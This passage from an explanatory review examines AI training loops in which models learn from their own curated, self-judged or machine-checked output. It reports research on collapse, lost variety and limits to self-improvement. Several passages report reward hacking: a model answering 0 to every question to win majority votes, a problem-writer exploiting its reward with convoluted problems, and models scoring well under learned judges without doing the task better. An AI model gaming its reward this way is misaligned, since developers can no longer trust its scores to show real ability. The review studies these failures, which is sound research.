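Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed loops of this kind. In their model, every item x has a reward r(x), which measures how much people like it, and people pick an item from a group with a probability proportional to e^r(x). If the groups are large, one round changes the model's distribution from p(x) to

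p(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r),

which is the earlier formula for filtering with e^r in place of the acceptance rate. Repeating the round multiplies the advantage. If people are twice as likely to pick "axolotl" as any other word, its odds double every time. It grows from 1 percent of the language to 56 percent after seven rounds and 91 percent after ten. Selection has saved the rare word that random sampling would probably have lost, but it is now eliminating "dog", "cat" and "horse".

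Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r rises every round until it reaches the maximum, while its variance falls to zero, so only the most-liked items remain. If several items tie for first place, they keep their original proportions, so some variety can survive. The other items would disappear even with unlimited data, unlike rare words in a replace loop, which disappear because samples are small. With large groups, t rounds of curation have the same effect as a common method of fitting chatbots to human preferences, which rewards a model for liked answers and penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. The equivalent penalty has a weight of 1/t, so it shrinks as the loop continues.

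They tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the reward was the probability that an image showed a plane, the loop collapsed to planes within ten rounds. A second reward seemed neutral, favouring images that a classifier could label with confidence, whatever the class. It still made the class proportions steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

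Mixing in real data prevented this. When two-thirds of each round's data were real, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data if the synthetic share is below 1/K, where K is the number of items people choose from. That limit is 25% for four images and 5% for 20. Staying below it seems far from necessary, since the experiment was stable with a synthetic share of one-third and, apparently, 20 images per choice.

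*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extended the theory to people whose tastes differ. A purely synthetic loop still converges, but a tiny change in preferences can change the outcome completely. For example, two equally popular items can coexist forever, but if one becomes even slightly more popular, it eventually takes over. When the loop includes the same minimum share of real data, small changes in preferences have only small effects.

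People's tastes may also adapt to what they see. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) show that any item can then become the only one the model produces, if the model and its users start out close enough to favouring it. People come to like what the model produces most, and their choices make the model produce more of it. With enough reference data in every round, the outcome is the same regardless of the starting point.

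Adding a second group of curators doesn't restore variety. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) considers a loop in which a company selects outputs first and the public selects from what remains. If their favourites overlap, only the shared ones survive, and the more the two agree, the less variety remains. The authors also prove that when favourites differ, no loop of this type can at once preserve what only one side likes, give both sides equal influence, and reach a result that doesn't depend on the starting point. Some curators may also be malicious, and in image experiments in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), mixing in a limited amount of real data did not protect the loop from manipulated choices.

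These theorems assume each item has a separate score, so they can't represent a preference for variety. They are also less worrying when the score depends on whether a verifier finds an answer correct, not on how much people like it. Many different answers can be correct, and they all tie for the highest score. In a program-writing experiment in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), the average number of distinct working programs per solved task rose from 2.8 to 4.1 as the model trained on its own verified output.

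The effect of filtering depends on what the verifier checks. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) measured how much a model's solutions to mathematics problems resembled one another, with higher scores meaning more repetition. With no filter, the score rose from 0.32 to 0.64. It rose to about 0.40 when a verifier checked only the final answers, and was 0.35 after five rounds when a verifier checked the reasoning.

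## What happens when the model is its own judge?

A model that trains only on its own judgments is in a closed loop. It can still improve for a while if it recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them, but the eigenvalue model was no better at recognising good answers than at producing them.

### The gap between recognising and producing

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the difference between these two abilities with what they call the generation-verification gap:

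gap = accuracy of the answers the judge keeps − accuracy of all the answers.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, 50 of them right, and then judges them itself. If it keeps 45 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones, 60 percent of the kept answers are right. The gap is the 10-point increase from the original 50 percent. The relative gap divides this increase by the 50 points of possible improvement, which gives 20 percent.

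In the main experiment, each model wrote 128 answers to every question in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and graded each one. The table shows the results for the Qwen-1.5 family when the models explained their reasoning, gave a score from 1 to 10, and kept answers scoring at least 8. The relative gap is an average over questions, so it can't be calculated directly from the other two columns.

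| Model size (billions of parameters) | Accuracy before judging | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

Larger models removed a larger share of their remaining errors, except for a dip at 7 billion parameters. Song, Zhang and colleagues conclude that small models can't improve themselves, but the smallest Qwen-2 model they tested gained 3.4 to 4.6 points when it ranked its answers by the probability it gave to the word "Correct" and kept the best. It lost 6.6 points with a strict fixed cut-off on the same probability, so the result depends partly on how researchers use the model's judgement.

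The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions, it was below 1 point for every Qwen-2 model, including one that answered 41 percent of the questions correctly. A model that has never learned a fact has little to check an answer against. Solutions to small sudoku puzzles are easier to check. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 9 percent of the puzzles, and 26 percent of the solutions it kept after checking were right. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing, because even an easy check takes some reasoning.

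When Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters trained repeatedly on the answers they had accepted, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar pace for all sizes. The example of 100 answers may explain why. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, then after one round of perfect training the model writes only answers the judge accepts. Judging these answers again removes none of them, even though only 60 percent are right. Real verdicts vary from one attempt to the next, so the process can take a few more rounds.

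### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain how a model can improve even when no information enters the loop. They attribute the gain to "sharpening", which means moving probability onto the answers that the model already rates highest. The simplest rating they use is the probability the model gives to a complete answer.

A model that writes word by word can miss its most likely answer. Suppose it begins an answer with "so" 60 percent of the time, followed by one of four equally likely endings, and with "thus" 40 percent of the time, followed by one particular ending in 90 percent of cases. Choosing the most likely word at each step produces a "so" answer that has a probability of only 15 percent. The most likely complete answer begins with "thus" and has a probability of 36 percent. A program that samples 50 answers and keeps the most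 likely one will almost certainly find it, but uses 50 times as much computation. Training the model on answers found this way lets it produce them in one attempt.

Sharpening therefore reduces the computation needed to get good answers without adding facts, and it helps only where the answer the model rates highest is a good one. It also requires many samples when the model rarely produces that answer. An answer with a probability of one in a million takes about a million samples to find. Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any method of this kind needs a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of the top-rated answer. Methods that explore unusual answers can avoid this requirement for some families of models.

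They also tested one round of training. For each question, a model wrote 50 answers and then trained on the one it gave the highest probability. On MATH, a set of harder math problems, the accuracy of Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-Mini rose by 19 percent relative to the original model choosing its answers word by word. It rose by 12 percent on logic puzzles but by only 2 percent on GSM8K. These figures somewhat overstate the typical gain, because the researchers chose promising combinations of model and task and reported the best point in each training run. In separate tests without training, choosing from more samples sometimes lowered accuracy when the model was poor at the task or when its most likely answers were too short to include the necessary working.

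### Training on majority votes

When answers are short, a model can also judge them by counting how often each one appears across its own attempts. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model answers each question several times, the most common final answer is treated as correct, and reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that match it. The updated model then votes again. This training signal should stay useful as long as the vote is more accurate than a single attempt.

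A model might answer each of 100 questions correctly in 40 percent of its attempts. On 60 of them, the wrong answers are scattered, so the right answer is the most common. On the other 40, one wrong answer appears in half the attempts and is the most common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model's most likely answer drives that answer's probability towards 1, whether or not it is right. In this example, accuracy would rise from 40 to 60 percent, but the model would stop giving the right answer to 40 questions.

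The proof was presented as an explanation of why accuracy collapses under majority voting, but for each question taken separately, it predicts only a plateau at the accuracy of the first vote. Accuracy can fall below that level only if what the model learns on one question affects its answers to others. This can happen when the model finds a shortcut that wins every vote. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports such a shortcut after 846 training steps. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters correctly worked out how much sugar a solution needed and how fast a wheel would turn, but gave 0 as its final answer to both questions. All its attempts agreed on 0, so it received the full reward.

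*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority voting in three Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Not every such run collapses, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) says researchers haven't settled when training without correct answers works. According to its review of earlier studies, some gains may have come from rewards unrelated to correctness or from test questions that had leaked into the training data, so a rising score doesn't show that the model learned anything from the votes.

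### Higher scores, fewer solvable problems

Training can really improve a model's accuracy on single attempts and still lower its pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Before training, the model in the example would solve about 99 of the 100 questions within ten attempts, but afterwards it would solve 60, however many attempts it made. Someone who checked only single attempts would see a large improvement and miss this loss.

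Song, Zhang and colleagues observed this pattern when the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model trained on its own judgments. Over successive rounds, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. They suggest that the model failed to identify rare correct answers and converged on wrong ones.

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, call a broader version of this "self-improvement reversal". In their experiments with repeated self-training, benchmark scores rose, but the models' output became less varied and the models got worse at problems unlike those they had trained on. The loss of variety may matter more than the benchmark gain for a system meant to improve itself indefinitely, because later rounds need varied attempts to choose from.

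### The self-confirming loop

In a self-confirming loop, the generator and the judge share the same mistakes, so training rewards confident errors and makes the model more confident in them. This can happen without an unusually strong bias toward the model's own answers, though Song, Zhang and colleagues found that models grading themselves most often gave 10 out of 10.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60 percent of the time and the right one 40 percent, and the judge accepts each answer in proportion to the probability it assigns that answer. The odds of the wrong answer start at 1.5 to 1. Each round, using a frozen copy of the first model as the judge multiplies these odds by 1.5, while using the latest model squares them. The table shows the share of wrong answers, assuming unlimited samples and perfect training.

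| Round | No judge | Frozen first model as judge | Latest model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 60% | 77% | 84% |
| 3 | 60% | 84% | 96% |
| 5 | 60% | 92% | more than 99.99% |

If the right answer had started at 60 percent, the same process would have made it almost certain. The verdicts and the level of agreement would be the same either way, so nothing inside the loop can show whether the model is converging on a right or a wrong answer.

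The column without a judge never changes, so the sampling error that causes losses in a replace loop can't be what makes the right answer disappear here. It disappears because training optimizes for the wrong target, and larger samples only make the loop follow that target more closely. Chen and colleagues also list self-confirming loops and model collapse as separate failures, although one loop can have both.

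### Code models that graded their own programs

Programming is a practical case because AI tools now both write and review code. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four code models on their own programs for five rounds, with 5,000 programs and 3,000 training steps in each round.

The experiment compared unfiltered training against two outside filters and two kinds of self-judgement. One outside filter kept programs that compiled, and the other removed short or repetitive ones. For self-judgement, the model wrote 20,000 programs and kept either the quarter it found most predictable or the quarter for which it most favoured the word "good" over "bad".

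The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two programming tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with the HumanEval+ score first. For each model, it includes the outside filter and the kind of self-judgement that scored highest on HumanEval+ after five rounds.

| Model | Before training | No filter | Outside filter | Self-judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1 billion | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
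| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama, 7 billion | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

Every model got much worse under every method. These results don't establish Song, Cai and Zhao's conclusion that stable training needs outside verification. Self-judgement beat the outside filters on HumanEval+ for three of the four models, and two models did best on MBPP+ with no filter. The outside filters were also weak, because neither tested whether a program did what the task required.

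Many of the differences are too small to interpret. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, and every reported score on it corresponds to a whole number of problems solved. This suggests one attempt per problem, although the paper describes 200. If there was only one, SantaCoder's lead of 10.4 to 7.9 percent under self-judgement is a difference of four problems.

The timing of the decline also makes a self-confirming loop unlikely as the main cause. When Qwen2.5-Coder judged its own output, its HumanEval+ score fell from 37.2 to 14.0 percent in the first round and only to 12.2 percent by the fifth. Errors that reinforce one another over many rounds can't explain such a large drop in the first round. None of the five methods trained the model on human-written code for the same length of time, so the training settings may have caused part of the damage.

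The study gives some evidence that self-judgement stopped selecting useful programs. By the fifth round, 32 percent of the programs Qwen2.5-Coder accepted passed a basic execution check, compared with 33 percent in the loop with no filter and 90 percent with the compilation filter. Song, Cai and Zhao also prove that a judge equally likely to accept every program has the same effect as no filter, which follows directly from the formula for filtering. They say that the "good or bad" judge reached this state as its acceptance scores rose. But that judge always kept the top quarter of programs, so its acceptance rate stayed at 25 percent. A judge with a fixed quota can still fail by ranking programs badly.

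### Separate judges and outside checks

If a separate model does the judging, its mistakes can be independent of the generator's. In tests within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families, Song, Zhang and colleagues found that the gap widened as the judge got larger, and narrowed as the generator got larger and its mistakes became harder to spot. A smaller judge did not always help a larger generator. This is a problem for the most capable model, which has no stronger model to judge it.

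Freezing the judge keeps its standards from drifting with the generator, but it doesn't correct the judge's existing mistakes. In the two-answer example, it only slowed the spread of the wrong answer. Song, Zhang and colleagues used a frozen 72-billion-parameter model to judge a 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's answers still became less varied over repeated rounds, because on some questions it converged on wrong answers that the judge accepted.

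If two judges each accept 30 percent of wrong answers and make their mistakes independently, only 9 percent of wrong answers pass both. If they make the same mistakes, the second judge adds nothing. A single model can also gain from judging its answers in different ways. When the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model kept only answers that passed three kinds of self-assessment, its gap was 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single kind. For the smallest model, the combination did slightly worse than the best single kind.

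*Co-rewarding* applies a similar idea to majority votes. The model answers each question and a rephrased version of it, and the vote on one version determines the reward for answers to the other. This makes it harder for a mistake caused by one wording to reinforce itself. *Co-rewarding* reports that voting accuracy stayed stable in the three Qwen models that declined under ordinary voting. The method can still reward wrong answers, since a model that answered 0 to everything would give matching answers to both versions.

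*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* trained groups of 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models, dividing a fixed amount of text among the models in each group. For each new round, it pooled the group's output and divided that among the models again. A single model did best at first, but over ten rounds the group of four had the lowest average perplexity. The group of 16 started badly and improved over time. In a 20-round extension, the best group size kept rising.

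This is only indirect evidence about self-judgement, because the models imitated one another's output and no judge selected it. They also began as copies of the same model and differed only in their training text, so they may have shared many mistakes. Each of the 16 models trained on a sixteenth of the data per round, so part of their advantage may have come from changing more slowly.

A developer can check each new model independently by testing it on questions with known answers, and stop when accuracy falls. With 400 questions and an accuracy near 50 percent, the typical sampling error is 2.5 points, so a 10-point fall would be easy to see. This test catches a collapse like the one in which every answer became 0, but it doesn't show which of the model's answers to other questions are wrong.

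Adding outside data to training could do more, but a small amount may not be enough. Song, Cai and Zhao added 250 fresh, verified examples to each round of 5,000 in a loop filtered by execution. After five rounds the model kept 18 percent of its starting score, compared with 25 percent without the fresh examples. Correcting every verdict worked much better in the Qwen-1.5 experiment. When Song, Zhang and colleagues replaced the 72-billion-parameter judge with the true answers, the 7-billion-parameter model no longer lost variety.

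## Do loops with checkable rewards keep improving?

When Song, Zhang and colleagues replaced a fallible judge with the true answers, their small model stopped losing variety. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards relies on the same kind of signal. An automatic test scores every attempt, so the reward doesn't depend on the model's evaluation of its own work.

### One round of training

The Chinese company DeepSeek described an early large run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it without giving it any worked solutions to copy. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each training step had four parts:

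1. The model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming.
2. A program scored each solution by comparing its final answer with a known one, or by running the submitted code against test cases. A separate reward covered formatting.
3. For each question, the program converted the 16 scores into advantages, where advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.
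4. An update to the model made solutions with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. A small penalty discouraged large departures from a recent version of the model.

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and we ignore the formatting reward, the advantages are:

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
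|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | none to penalise |

A rare correct answer is strongly reinforced, but a question has no effect on training if the model always gets it wrong or always gets it right.

The model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7 percent.

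The R1-Zero run needed questions with known answers or tests, but no human explanations. (The finished product, DeepSeek-R1, did train on thousands of example conversations, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.) The loop still wasn't closed, because every score came from a check that didn't depend on the model. The base model had also learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have learned indirectly from other AI systems.

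Each verdict carries at most one bit, so the verdicts from the whole run add up to less than 0.7 megabytes. This makes it plausible that training mostly selected among abilities the base model already had. However, a model can also learn from scratch with a small signal, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games from their rules alone.

### Problems that a model sets for itself

DeepSeek's method still needs a supply of questions. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the model write its own. The model proposes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then has to work out the program, the input or the output from the other two, or from several examples. The computer rejects programs that crash or give different outputs when run twice.

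The model earns rewards for both proposing and solving problems. If it solves a proposed problem in a fraction s of its attempts, it earns 1 − s for proposing it, or nothing if s is 0 or 1. For example, it earns 0.875 for proposing a problem it solves once in eight attempts.

Training on these programming puzzles alone raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model on standard tests from 40.2 to 50.4 percent. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems people had collected. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, which the puzzles did not directly cover. Larger models gained more: 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. On puzzles like those used in training, the two larger models were still improving after 200 steps, while the smallest had levelled off.

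Absolute Zero still started from a model trained on human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik and Dolev, 2026) started from random weights. One model writes programs, a computer runs them, and a second model learns to predict their output. The second model's test loss on several kinds of natural data, which neither model had trained on, fell predictably as the researchers used more computing power. A lower loss is still far from useful ability, but it shows that a model in such a loop can learn something about real data without imitating any.

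### What ended the gains

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed the outside check as well. One copy of a model, the questioner, writes mathematics problems, and another, the solver, answers each several times. The solver's most common answer counts as correct. R-Zero therefore belongs with the self-judging loops, although people often cite it alongside Absolute Zero. After three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter model gained 3.81 points on tests of general reasoning.

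Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Its average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2 to 49.1 percent by the third round, then fell to 34.6 percent by the tenth. They found that many of the problems R-Zero generated were invalid, for example because they left out a necessary condition, and that many others repeated the same task in different words.

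R-Zero's filter increased the share of invalid problems. To select moderately difficult problems, it keeps those on which the solver's answers partly agree, but ambiguous problems probably also produce partial agreement. In the fifth round, 39.5 percent of the questioner's problems were valid, compared with 27.6 percent of those that passed the filter. To test whether invalid problems affected performance, Li and colleagues trained the model on 1,273 problems, of which 507 were invalid. Repairing the invalid ones raised the model's final score from 46.5 to 49.9 percent.

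Their alternative, R-Quest, trains the solver to reject invalid problems and uses a frozen copy of the base model to detect repeats.

| | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Best mathematics score in rounds 1–5 | 49.1% | 51.6% |
| Mathematics score in round 10 | 34.6% | 51.9% |
| Valid problems in round 1 | 76.5% | 88.0% |
| Valid problems in round 10 | 49.0% | at least 94.5% |
| Share of problems in the five commonest types, round 5 | 69% | 24% |
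| Most common answer correct on valid problems, round 10 | 2% | 55% |

R-Quest prevented the decline, but it gained 5.5 points in its first five rounds and only 0.3 more in the next five. This looks like a plateau, though ten rounds are too few to show whether it would last. R-Quest also isn't a closed loop, because a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, labelled the examples that taught the solver to recognise invalid problems. Some of these examples went back into training every round.

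Other self-improving systems kept improving for different numbers of rounds. *EvoCoT* (2025) reports little or no gain after one or two rounds, and a Llama model got worse. Marvo, described in *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), peaked on most tests in round five or six, while the accuracy of the training questions it generated fell from 68.5 to 43.6 percent. The model in *MM-Zero* (2026) was still improving when the researchers ended training after five rounds. In *RemoteZero* (2026), gains on a geospatial reasoning test almost stopped by the sixth round, but the researchers attribute this mainly to the fixed supply of data, because performance kept improving when they added more.

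Falling accuracy in a loop's own answers isn't always a sign that the model is getting worse. *AERO* (2026) reports that the most common answer was right only 35 percent of the time by the fifth round, and attributes this to the problems getting harder. In R-Zero, scores on fixed tests also fell, so harder problems can't fully explain the drop in accuracy there.

The decline can also be hard to predict. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked in round four and began a clear decline in round nine, but four common measures, including entropy and variety of wording, didn't predict it. They found an earlier sign by training a small model on one round's problems and solutions, then measuring how much its prediction error rose on the next round's. By round three the error no longer rose, which suggests the new data added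 little. Stopping at that point avoids the decline but doesn't restart the improvement.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, conclude that the choice of problems matters more for stability than the reward. With a strict filter on which self-made problems entered training, their loops stayed stable under every reward they tested, including one for agreement among the model's own answers. Without the filter, none of those rewards kept the loops stable. When the solver was rewarded for agreement, giving the questioner access to true answers sped up collapse, because clean problems helped the solver settle on consistent wrong answers sooner. Stability doesn't guarantee improvement, though, because a stable loop may have stopped learning.

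### A loop that ran for 200 rounds

In the longest of these experiments, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, 2026) trained models to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. They began with 3,323 theorems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained extensively on Lean.

In each round, the solver attempted every theorem eight times. For each theorem it had never proved, a second copy of the model, the conjecturer, proposed a simpler related problem, which the solver also attempted. A third copy, the guide, scored the proposals for relevance and clarity. The conjecturer's reward was highest for relevant, clear problems that the solver could solve, but not easily.

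The solver was still proving new theorems late in the run. In fewer than 80 rounds, it passed the estimated ceiling of the best ordinary reinforcement learning method tested, and its own estimated ceiling was 7 percent higher. Both ceilings are extrapolated from fitted curves, so they are less certain than the count of theorems proved. After 200 rounds, the solver, a small model, had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. The comparison favours the solver because it had trained on the same theorems and made about 1,600 attempts at most of the unsolved ones.

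Without the guide, the conjecturer learned to exploit its reward. Its problems grew long and convoluted, and more than 80 percent of them ended up with conclusions of the form "this or that or that". Lean could still check proofs of these problems, but they didn't help the solver with the original theorems. Freezing the conjecturer didn't work well either, because the solver soon learned all it could from a fixed range of problems.

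Bailey and colleagues read problems from a long trial run to look for flaws, then rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. Their result is good evidence that a loop with a strict checker can improve for much longer than R-Zero did, but the designers partly determined which problems the loop favoured.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning with checkable rewards teaches models to solve new problems. They compared pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after training. If training adds abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than the original even when both get many attempts.

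In one set of experiments, models trained with checkable rewards solved more problems on a single attempt than the original models did, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This pattern held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. With 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of one mathematics test than its trained version. In another run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

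For example, suppose a test has 100 problems. Before training, a model solves 50 of them in 60 percent of attempts and the other 50 in 2 percent. Training raises the success rate on the easier 50 to 96 percent. It also raises the rate on 20 of the harder ones to 50 percent, but the model stops solving the remaining 30.

| Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
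| 1 | 31% | 58% |
| 10 | 59% | 70% |
| 25 | 70% | 70% |
| 100 | 93% | 70% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 70% |

A correct reward can cause this loss. If the model makes 16 attempts at a problem it solves 2 percent of the time, there is a 72 percent chance that all of them fail. The attempts then get equal scores, so the problem doesn't directly affect the update. Updates from easier problems can still make the rare successful approach even less likely.

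Yue and colleagues also found that, on AIME 2024, the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model could not. The base model already gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, training on solutions from a stronger model raised pass@k at every number of attempts, but the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from.

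These results apply to the models and training runs tested, and the largest model had 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake its base model. The run by Bailey and colleagues is evidence that it can, at least in formal proof. Their method also outperformed parallel sampling, in which a model makes many attempts without learning from them. But they counted how many of the training theorems the model proved at any point in the run, so this isn't a pass@k comparison on new problems.

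*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) is a direct reply. It accepts that standard training has no effective way past the base model's limits, because the problems that most require new methods produce no successes to reward. But it argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can get past those limits. It tests this fairly, by checking whether the trained model solves problems that the base model fails when both get the same large number of attempts.

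New abilities are also hard to distinguish from more reliable ones on long tasks. If a proof takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 10 percent of the time, it will complete the proof about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90 percent, the model will complete the proof 35 percent of the time. It could already do each step occasionally before training, but it would almost never have finished the proof. Tests that use short problems can miss this effect.

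### Losing variety under correct rewards

A correct reward treats all right solutions as equally good, but training can still favour the commonest one. Suppose a model gives one right solution a probability of 30 percent, another 10 percent, and wrong solutions the remaining 60 percent. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each solution has its own adjustable score, and the average change in that score is

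probability × (reward − average reward).

The average reward is 0.4, so one update raises the scores of the two correct solutions by 0.18 and 0.06 times the step size. With a step size of 1, the odds between them rise from 3:1 to about 3.4:1. Both solutions become more probable, but repeated updates increasingly favor the more common one. Filtering followed by perfect imitation would have left the odds at 3:1.

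Entropy usually falls as this training proceeds. In the experiments by Bailey and colleagues, one popular method reduced entropy so much that it performed worst of the three compared. The loss of entropy also harmed the conjecturer, because its reward depends on problems that the solver solves only some of the time, and a solver that always does the same thing leaves few such problems.

But low entropy explains only part of the fall in pass@k. Yue and colleagues made a trained model sample more randomly until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

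Other remedies have had mixed results. Increasing the attempts per question from 8 to 32 raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model left single-attempt accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Bailey and colleagues had more success training only on correct solutions to problems that the solver got right at most half the time, which kept easy problems from dominating the updates.

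Self-made problems need variety too. *R-Diverse* (2026) argues that checks for repetition can fail because they cover only the current batch, so old problems can return in later rounds, and because they compare wording, so they miss problems that require the same reasoning. In R-Zero's fifth round, the wording check split the most common type of problem into 22 supposedly different groups. In Absolute Zero, the model is shown its earlier problems and asked for something different, and removing this step lowered mathematics scores by about 5 points. However, when Li and colleagues doubled the number of comparisons used to reject repeats, the problems became more varied but the solver did worse, possibly because the stricter check removed harder versions of familiar problems.

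A training run can fail even when the reward is correct and humans wrote the tasks. Chen and colleagues cite work by Lin in which the single-attempt accuracy of models trained to write code rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. The reward tested whether the code was correct, and penalties for changing the model too much didn't prevent the collapse.

### Rewards that pass wrong work

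A checkable reward may measure less than what the developers want. A test of final answers, for example, also rewards lucky guesses, which are more common when there are few possible answers. If a model can properly solve 10 percent of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest at random, it gets 32.5 percent right on average, and 69 percent of its rewarded answers are guesses. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as in AIME, random guesses almost never pass.

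Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses explained their results. On the hardest GSM8K questions that the models solved, the base model had at least one soundly reasoned solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the base model's lead. But the check required only one sound solution per question, so it doesn't show how much unsound reasoning earned a reward. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues more broadly that a model can earn rewards for correct answers with written reasoning that nobody can verify, or that played no important part in reaching the answer.

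Learned judges are easier to exploit than rewards a program can check. DeepSeek avoided them for reasoning tasks because models learned to score well without doing the task better. It did use them for general helpfulness, which no simple program can score, but only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Longer training risked the same problem.

A proof checker such as Lean is much stricter, but it checks a proof only against the statement it receives. If the Lean translation of a theorem is wrong, a valid proof may establish the wrong thing, or the statement may be impossible to prove. Bailey and colleagues started with 5,000 automatically translated problems and removed those that another AI model judged unprovable because of translation errors, which left 3,323.

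### Discoveries that a computer can check

AI systems that work against a mechanical check can also produce new results, such as AlphaEvolve's faster routines for multiplying matrices. Chen and colleagues rank verifiers from most to least reliable: proof checkers, program tests, learned judges, and a model's confidence in its own answers. They place AlphaEvolve and FunSearch, another system that discovers algorithms, in the top two levels. Across the papers they surveyed, loops with more reliable verifiers improved more, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law.

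No model could have copied such results from human text. They are hard to reconcile with claims that AI systems can only repeat known answers or must get worse once they go beyond human data. However, the results don't show how much of the underlying models' ability came from checkable rewards rather than from human text, larger models or longer searches.

Pass@k matters in practice for discoveries of this kind, because a system needs only one valid proof to settle an open problem, and a checker can find it among thousands of failed attempts. Training that makes a model more reliable on familiar problems but removes its rare successes could therefore make it worse at mathematical discovery. A new proof can also become training data that no person wrote, and its correctness doesn't depend on the model that found it.

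## Is there a proof that a closed loop cannot improve itself?

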